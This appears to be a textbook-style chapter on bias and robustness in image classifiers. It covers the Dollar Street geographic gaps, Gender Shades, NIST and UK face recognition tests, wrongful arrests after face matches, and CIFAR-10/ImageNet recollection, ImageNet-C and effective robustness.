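In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested cloud services already in use from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, plus one network trained on public data. The test photographs came from Dollar Street, a project that sent photographers into 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's income. The researchers dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 117. Annotators counted a system as correct on a photograph if any of its top five guesses matched the label.

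All six systems were more accurate in richer homes. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for families living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All five cloud services mistook a bar of soap in a Nepalese home for food.

DeVries and colleagues blamed the geography of the training pictures and the habit of collecting them with English search words. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns very different pictures from the same search in English. However, some of the gap comes from the test labels. Dollar Street sorts some objects by what people use them for, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which relabelled the collection, gives the example of a straw mat filed under "bed". A system that answers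 "mat" has recognised the object but is marked wrong. Labelling by use does not explain the errors on soap.

### When a classifier exaggerates an imbalance

A classifier can also make an imbalance in its training pictures worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this on imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity they calculated

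bias towards women = pictures with a woman ÷ pictures with a woman or a man

Zhao and colleagues measured an activity's gender bias as the share of its pictures labeled as showing a woman rather than a man. They calculated this share once from the training labels and again from the model's predictions on new pictures. The amplification is the second share minus the first. Suppose 300 training pictures show cooking, 198 with a woman and 102 with a man. The bias is 198 ÷ 300 = 0.66. If the model labels 100 new pictures as cooking and identifies the person as a woman in 84 of them, the bias is 0.84 and the amplification is 0.18. Zhao and colleagues found these two ratios for cooking.

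A model can produce this effect just by choosing the most probable answer. If the person's gender is hard to see in a cooking picture, a well-trained model gives "woman" a probability of about 0.66, so it answers "woman" every time. If 53% of the pictures were that unclear and the model got the rest right, the predicted share of women would be 0.47 × 0.66 + 0.53 = 0.84.

Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification over 212 activities was 0.050, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average rose to 0.072 for activities where one gender made up more than 70% of the training pictures. For 66 kinds of object in COCO, another widely used collection, the average was 0.036.

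Zhao and colleagues reduced this amplification by adjusting the predictions for a whole batch of pictures together, to keep each activity's gender ratio within 0.05 of its training value. On test pictures, the adjustment cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, however, the predicted share of men rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with about a third in the training data. The method also needs many pictures at once, and it aims to match the training data's gender imbalance, which may itself be unacceptable.

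The measure is also flawed because it ignores the overall share of men and women in the collection. If 70% of the people in a collection are men, an activity with 55% men leans towards women, yet the formula counts it as leaning towards men. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) describes a later measure, by Wang and Russakovsky, that accounts for the overall share.

### What changed in ImageNet

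In January 2019 ImageNet's organisers disabled downloads of the full collection, apart from the 1,000 competition classes, while they reviewed its labels for people. Yang and colleagues, who included some of the organisers, judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people offensive or otherwise unsafe. Of the rest, they thought only 158 described something visible in a photograph, unlike categories such as "philanthropist". The organisers later removed 2,702 of the categories. Yang and colleagues also planned a tool for rebalancing the images in the remaining categories by gender, skin colour and age.

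The next concern was privacy. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues found faces in 243,198 of the competition's 1,431,093 pictures, or 17%. They made a version with the faces blurred, and recognition accuracy hardly changed.

Removing categories did not affect the 1,000 competition classes, and neither change addressed where the photographs came from. Developers who start from a network trained on those classes still inherit the geographic skew that Shankar and colleagues measured.

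### Audits of web-scale collections in 2025 and 2026

Many newer models learn from pictures paired with captions, gathered automatically from the web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in the English captions of three such collections, looking at pictures of 20 common subjects such as houses, roads and flags. Of the pictures they could locate, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. More than half of the captions gave no location, so the true shares could differ.

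South America's share rose sharply, to 26.4%, among pictures with Spanish captions, which supports the explanation that DeVries and colleagues had offered. The variety of the pictures also matters. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenery and bridges.

Auditing the people in these collections is harder because the software that estimates age, gender, race and emotion from faces has biases of its own, as Yang and colleagues pointed out about an earlier audit of ImageNet. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) used such software on a sample of a million image links and found similar results for the English and multilingual parts. A larger collection does not necessarily solve the problem. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites earlier work in which a collection of 2 billion pairs produced more bias than one of 400 million.

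The collections are also hard to inspect. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined one with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, whose makers released a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures. Links break, so two developers who use the same list can end up with different training data.

### Running the check

Suppose a company has trained a classifier on 20,000 photographs of 117 household objects and wants to sell it in an app for blind people. The evaluator first tabulates the sources, places and dates of the photographs and compares them with the expected use. Basu and colleagues counted a country as overrepresented if its share was at least 1.5 times what it should be, and underrepresented if it was less than two-thirds of that.

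| Country | Training pictures | Share of training | Share of expected users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,000 | 45% | 25% | 1.8 |
| India | 420 | 2.1% | 30% | 0.07 |
| United Kingdom | 2,000 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Elsewhere | 8,580 | 42.9% | 35% | 1.2 |

India falls far below the threshold, and its 420 pictures come to fewer than four per object, too few to show the range of soaps in Indian homes. *SNAP* (2025) reports that camera data survives on only 1–6% of pictures in collections built from web crawls, so for many collections the evaluator will have to estimate such a table from captions.

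Labels need a similar table, with classes in the rows and attributes that might correlate with them, such as gender or country, in the columns. Looking through a hundred pictures of each important class will usually show whether one class name covers several kinds of object, and can also show whether the object nearly always appears with the same background.

The next check is the cross-dataset test, which measures the classifier's accuracy on labelled pictures from another source. If the classifier scores 90% on its own test set and 70% on the new pictures, training a second classifier on the new source can help explain the drop. If the second classifier scores 72% on the new pictures, they are simply harder. If it scores 88%, the original training pictures are the likely cause, and adding pictures from the new source should help.

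The results belong in a document that stays with the data. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed one modelled on the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), about why and how the data was collected, what it contains and which uses to avoid. One question is whether the dataset contains every possible instance or only a sample.

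The idea became well known, but filling in the sheet is voluntary. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked the documentation of 16 collections, most of them text benchmarks, in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* All gave some information about where the material came from, but none specified which users the scores were meant to represent. Without that, nobody can fill in the fourth column of the table above, so the evaluator has to ask whoever plans to deploy the classifier who the expected users are.

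## Measuring errors separately for each group of people

Once evaluators know what the training photographs show, they can guess which people a classifier will fail on. To test the guess, they split the test set by attributes that might matter, such as sex, age or skin colour, and calculate the error rate for each group.

The overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 40% of one group and 1% of everyone else. If that group makes up 5% of the test set, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%, and the developer can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy.

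### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known test of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined three commercial products that label a face as male or female. None of the companies had published accuracy figures for this feature on existing benchmarks, and those benchmarks would not have revealed much anyway. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

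Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin colours. The scale is coarse, though, and half of its types cover people usually seen as white.

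In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

| Group | People | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
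| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper derives these rates from what it calls "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of faces labelled female that belong to women. Its numbers are consistent only if these rates are the share of each group's faces that the product labelled wrongly.

The overall error rate depends heavily on the mix of people in the test set. If Microsoft's error rate for each group stayed the same, a test set with the same mix as IJB-A would give an overall error of about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

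Splitting results by one attribute at a time can also mislead. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people and 4.7% on lighter-skinned people, but darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of any group. Nearly all the errors on darker-skinned people were women whom the product labelled as men.

Photo quality could have contributed to the differences in error rates, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included people with both lighter and darker skin. In that subset, Microsoft's system made errors only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. All the portraits showed cooperative people facing a camera, so error rates would probably be higher on ordinary photographs.

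### How many people each group needs

A group's error rate is only as reliable as the number of people in the group. The usual 95% margin for an error rate p measured on n people is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

IBM's 34.7% error rate on 271 darker-skinned women has a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points either way. When a test finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of people tested. Microsoft made no mistakes on 385 lighter-skinned men, so its true error rate for them could be up to 0.8%. The gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance. But the South African subset contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a perfect score on so few people is compatible with an error rate of 11%.

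Groups shrink quickly as evaluators combine attributes. If they divide 1,000 people by sex, two skin categories and five age bands, the 20 groups have 50 people each on average. An error rate of 10% then has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points, and a few groups will have high measured error rates by chance. It is better to choose the groups that matter before testing and collect extra photographs of the smallest ones.

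### What changed after the audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions. The audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
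| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos were roughly as bad in 2018 as the other three had been in 2017, which suggests that public criticism caused much of the improvement. But five companies are a small sample, and the three that improved knew which benchmark the critics had used, so some of their improvement may be limited to official portraits like those in it. IBM's error on darker-skinned women was still many times its error on lighter-skinned men. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender feature.

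### Guessing gender, checking an identity and searching a database

Gender Shades tested products that classify the gender of a face. These products did not identify people, but the paper is often cited as evidence that police face recognition is unreliable. Three face-analysis tasks use the same kind of neural network but have very different errors.

| Task | What the software does | Typical use | Serious error |
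|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classification | Gives a face one of two labels | Advertising, sorting photographs | Wrong label |
| Verification | Compares two photographs | Unlocking a phone, passport gates | Accepts an impostor or rejects the right person |
| Identification | Compares one photograph with a whole database | Police searches | Points to an innocent person |

For verification and identification, the network turns each face into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for photographs of the same person close together. The software calculates a similarity score for two faces and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of photographs of different people that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of photographs of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers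 the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

A search of a large database can wrongly match many people even when the false match rate is very low. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software, at its default threshold, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or about one in 19. Because the search involved more than 13 million comparisons, the false match rate was only around two in a million. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. Amazon replied that police should use a much stricter threshold.

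### A search of one million photographs

Suppose police search a database of 1,000,000 photographs for a person who is not in it. The expected number of false matches is the number of photographs multiplied by the false match rate. At a rate of one in a million, the search returns one innocent person on average, and the chance that it returns at least one is 63%. At ten times that rate, it returns ten on average, and almost every search returns at least one.

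The higher rate usually applies only to comparisons within the person's own group, because people of the same sex and similar ancestry are the most likely to resemble each other. If that group supplies 100,000 of the 1,000,000 photographs, the search returns 100,000 × 0.00001 + 900,000 × 0.000001 = 1.9 people on average. This number rises towards ten as the group's share of the database grows, so a group's over-representation in a collection of arrest photographs adds to the risk.

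The reliability of a match also depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. Suppose police make 100 searches, 40 of the wanted people are in the database, and the software finds all 40. At the lower false match rate, the searches also return about 100 innocent people, so 29% of the matches are correct. At the higher rate, they return about 1,000 innocent people, so 4% of the matches are correct.

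Many police systems apply no threshold and list the closest faces in order, perhaps the top 50, however poor the resemblance. Such a search always returns someone, even when the suspect has no photograph in the database. An officer then compares the faces by eye, which is harder with a large database because the closest lookalike among a million people will usually resemble the suspect more than the closest among a thousand.

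### NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests any face recognition algorithm that a developer submits. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) measured how error rates differed between groups of people for 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

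False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and for some algorithms by a factor of more than 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low false match rates on East Asian faces. False non-match rates varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

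NIST tested database searches on 1.6 million arrest photographs from the FBI. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that false positives were more common for African American women. Not every algorithm showed this effect, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table that the agency updated in March 2025, still reports differences in face recognition error rates by age, sex and region of birth. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, then compares pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region. At that rate, a search of a million photographs would return about 30 false matches. According to NIST, false matches happen mainly because two faces have similar shapes, and they occur even in pristine photographs.

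The Security Industry Association, which represents sellers of the technology, argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that NIST accepts early-stage algorithms that companies are unlikely to sell, and that the most accurate algorithms show no detectable differences between groups. NIST's own findings on database searches partly support this. The argument depends on police buying the best algorithms and setting them correctly, which British tests show they do not always do.

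### Britain's tests of police algorithms

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. At the recommended threshold the software spotted 89% of the people on the list. With a watchlist of 10,000 it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, and the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At lower thresholds it wrongly flagged Black people more often.

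The laboratory's test of a different algorithm, which police use to search the Police National Database, went much worse. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. They give the share of searches that return a wrong candidate when the person is not in the database. At a low threshold setting, the figures were:

| Group | Searches returning a wrong candidate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
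| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The error rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and almost all of the errors for Black people involved Black women, much as with Face++ in 2017. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that had shown no statistically significant bias in testing.

The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had already tried to remedy the bias by ordering a higher threshold, but reversed the order within about a month because forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

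### Whether balanced data closes the gap

The most common explanation for such gaps is that the training photographs include too few people from the groups with higher error rates, and the usual remedy is to add more. The Chinese algorithms in NIST's study support this explanation, since their developers presumably trained on many East Asian faces. The improvement that Raji and Buolamwini found when they retested companies' classifiers is weaker evidence. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the data.

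The results for Face++ fit the explanation poorly. A Chinese developer is unlikely to have had an unusually large supply of darker-skinned men's faces, yet Face++ had its lowest error rate on them. Of its roughly 95 errors on darker-skinned people, about 93 were women labelled as men. This looks more like a bias towards "male" for darker faces than a general lack of training on them. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might be a proxy for face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that the training data lacked.

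Two experiments tested whether balanced training data gives equal accuracy across groups. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 networks on data with seven different ratios of men to women (*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, 2020). Equal numbers did not give equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found that a network trained only on African faces had smaller accuracy gaps between racial groups than a network trained on equal numbers from each group (*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, 2021).

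Adding training photographs of a group on which a classifier does badly often helps, but equal numbers of photographs do not guarantee equal error rates. A developer who says that the data are balanced still has to show the error rate for each group. Instead of trying to find the right mix of photographs, some developers train directly for worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

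### Wrongful arrests

*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) discusses the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. This added little evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to stop making arrests based on face recognition results alone.

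By 2026, facial recognition had contributed to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In each case the software identified the wrong person, an error that is unavoidable when searching large numbers of faces. Each arrest also required a human error, which is the main subject of the lawsuits.

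Some of these errors began with a poor photograph and the handling of other evidence. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) concerns Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, whom police accused over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The complaint alleges that officers searched with a low-quality image and that the warrant application omitted evidence in his favour, including licence plate records indicating that his vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident.

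Other errors came from treating a software suggestion as an identification. In a letter about Kimberlee Williams, the ACLU (2026) quotes a bank investigator's memo to a Maryland detective. The investigator first wrote that face recognition software "suggested" her as the suspect, then that a comparison of photographs "resulted in the identification of Williams". In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's own liability depends on how it trained its officers.

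Police can also get a search warrant without telling the judge that they used face recognition, as Cleveland police did in a murder case. Their search for a suspect returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the ACLU of Ohio, and they settled on one man, Mr Tolbert. The trial judge excluded the evidence from his home, and prosecutors appealed. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argued in a brief on the case that police cannot treat a match as a positive identification. The case is about the warrant and does not show that Tolbert was innocent.

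Wrongful arrests can do severe harm. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, in September 2026 after spending six months in jail over bank frauds (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). A Florida father lost $45,000 and, for a time, contact with his daughter (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*).

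Differences in error rates between groups matter in police face searches even though people make the final mistake. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments that found African Americans were more likely to be subjected to face searches. If police search for members of one group twice as often, and the false match rate for that group is ten times as high, its innocent members face up to twenty times as many false matches.

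### The Kentucky ruling of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays Reuters' report, quotes the judge's holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That is the usual basis for qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages. Meredith rejected that defence at this stage. He also saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued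 the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he reached his conclusion.

The ruling lets the case go forward, but it does not decide whether Kilmer broke the law and does not bind other courts. The complaint says that the detective's department already treated face recognition only as a source of leads, so a good written policy did not prevent the arrest.

Rules about accuracy protect people less than rules about corroboration. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires police to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and to set a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but it leaves the percentage for each department to fill in. A department that chose 99% and applied it to each comparison would accept a false match rate of up to 1%, which could mean falsely matching as many as 10,000 innocent people in a search of a million photographs. To protect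 anyone, the policy would have to set a maximum false match rate for each group, at the threshold and database size the department uses.

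## Testing on newly collected and degraded images

Counting errors by group reuses pictures the developer already has, but an evaluator can also test a classifier on new ones. The two standard ways to get them are to collect a new test set by the original procedure and to degrade the existing test pictures with noise, blur or simulated weather. Degrading pictures takes little work because the labels stay the same. In 2018 and 2019 researchers applied both methods to the best-known benchmarks, and accuracy fell sharply each time.

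### Collecting CIFAR-10 a second time

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers took the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords, and paid students to check them. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated this process to collect new images.

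The researchers first traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword, because a class can contain an unexpected mix of pictures. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, was "stealth bomber". They kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One researcher, acting as the students had, then picked about 9,000 unused pictures by following the original instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. They sampled about 2,000 of the rest, matching each keyword's share in CIFAR-10, and removed near-copies of the old pictures. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was finished.

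All 30 models lost accuracy. Widely used networks that scored about 93% on the old test scored about 85% on the new one, and the best fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. A year later, with more models, Recht and colleagues found that the scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model with 93% accuracy on the old test should get about 84.5% on the new one, and a model with 97% should get about 91.2%. Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one.

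### Collecting ImageNet a second time

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the original pictures, and used ones uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained pictures from the original validation set, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both old and new pictures. They then chose ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, matching their selection frequencies to those of the original pictures.

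| Network | Accuracy on the original set | Accuracy on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (the Toronto design of 2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% |

These are top-1 figures. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. The ranking again hardly changed, and the scores lay near a line, this time with a slope of 1.11.

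### What the new scores rule out

Tuning to the old test sets is unlikely to be the main cause of the drops. Researchers had reused both sets for years, and choosing the highest scorer among many designs partly selects for luck on those particular pictures, so the published scores could have been too high. If that explained the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of selection, but they lost the least.

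The experiment can't rule out a penalty that is the same for every model. Detecting one would require a second test set drawn at the same time as the first and kept hidden since, and Recht and colleagues didn't know of one for either benchmark.

For CIFAR-10 they also checked several other explanations, and none came close to the eight points that typical networks had lost.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | Size of the effect |
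|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculated the margin for about 2,000 pictures | About 1.2 points either way |
| Near-copies of training pictures in the old test | Found about 800 among 10,000 | At most 1 point |
| Settings tuned to the old test | Retuned one network for the new test | 85.25% to 85.84% |
| A different kind of picture | Added half of the new set to the training data | 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another |

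The experiment in the last row is a weak test, since it added only about 1,000 pictures to 50,000.

Recht and colleagues used a simple model to show that a small change in the mix of pictures could produce the pattern. Suppose every classifier makes five times as many errors on hard pictures as on easy ones, and hard pictures make up 10% of the old test and 40% of the new one. A good classifier with error rates of 2% on easy pictures and 10% on hard ones goes from 2.8% errors on the old test to 5.2% on the new. A worse one, with rates of 6% and 30%, goes from 8.4% to 15.6%. The ranking stays the same, but the better classifier loses 2.4 percentage points and the worse one loses 7.2. Recht and colleagues offered the model as an illustration and did not claim that it was the true cause.

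Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr photographs, this time favouring those that more workers had selected. All three sets have correct labels, but average accuracy varies by 14 points across them.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
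| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original set had an average frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set was no harder, yet scores on it were almost 12 points lower. Noise in the frequencies could explain part of the gap. Ten votes give only a rough estimate, and raw Flickr results include many poor matches, most of which ImageNet's makers had already filtered out of the original set. A new photograph that seven in ten workers selected is therefore more likely than an original one with the same frequency to be a poor match that got extra votes by chance. The matched set may therefore be harder than its frequencies suggest.

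The experiment also did not establish which features make the new pictures harder. The researchers suggested small objects, colour filters and unusual poses. The features responsible seem to reduce models' accuracy more than people's, which on average was about the same for old and new CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Degrading the images with noise, blur and weather

Finding and labelling pictures is most of the work of collecting a new test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided it by using software to alter ImageNet's validation pictures, as described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their test, ImageNet-C, first appeared in July 2018 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018).

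ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital faults such as pixelation. Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every picture. Networks should not be trained on these corruptions, because the aim is to test them on kinds of damage that were not in their training data.

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet:

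corruption error = network's errors summed over five severities ÷ AlexNet's errors summed over the same five

Suppose a network has error rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on increasingly foggy pictures, and AlexNet has 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The sums are 300 and 375, so the network's corruption error for fog is 300/375, or 80%. The mean corruption error is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

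That figure partly reflects how well a network does without fog, since a network that is better on clean pictures will usually be better on foggy ones too. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error first. If the clean errors are 24% for the network and 43% for AlexNet, the sums become 300 − 5 × 24 = 180 and 375 − 5 × 43 = 160, and the relative corruption error is 112.5%. The network makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy more.

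| Network | Error on clean pictures | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 had nearly half AlexNet's error on clean images but lost slightly more accuracy when images were corrupted. Newer and larger networks lost less. Adjusting the contrast of each image before classification slightly lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error, to 74.5%. Training on corrupted images is a limited remedy, because earlier experiments had found that networks trained on one type of blur did not cope with others.

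Much milder changes also altered models' predictions. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short image sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the last. When the frames differed in scale, a ResNet-18 changed its top prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Effective robustness

The straight lines in the recollection experiments suggested a better way to judge claims of robustness. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test, and another from 90% to 76%. The 90% model still has the higher score, but it lost 14 points where the other lost five. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing each model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

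effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to many standard models. On the recollected ImageNet, the line found by Recht and colleagues has a slope of 1.11 and an offset of −20.2, so a classifier with 72% on the original set should get 1.11 × 72 − 20.2, or about 60%. If it gets 70%, its effective robustness is 10 points. If it gets 60%, it has none, however good 60% may look beside older models. (Taori and colleagues fit the line on a stretched scale, which suits percentages near 0 or 100 better.)

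"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) reports tests of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods meant to improve robustness helped little or not at all on four newly collected datasets, including methods that worked on artificially corrupted images. Across the models that were not standard ImageNet networks, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on the recollected ImageNet was only 0.24. A good score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will cope with new photographs.

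Training on much more varied data was the only remedy that helped on several datasets, and the gains were small. The best models on the re-collected ImageNet gained about one to two points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

A model can have high effective robustness and still perform badly on shifted images. Some networks trained on deliberately altered pictures averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness in a test that scored models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But those built on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinary ResNet-50 networks. An evaluator should check that a remedy raises accuracy on the shifted images as well as effective robustness.

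### CLIP and the variety of its training data

The first large gains came in 2021 with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to match 400 million web pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest, so it needs no ImageNet labels. On seven tests made of newly collected pictures, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test and accuracy on the new pictures by up to 75%.

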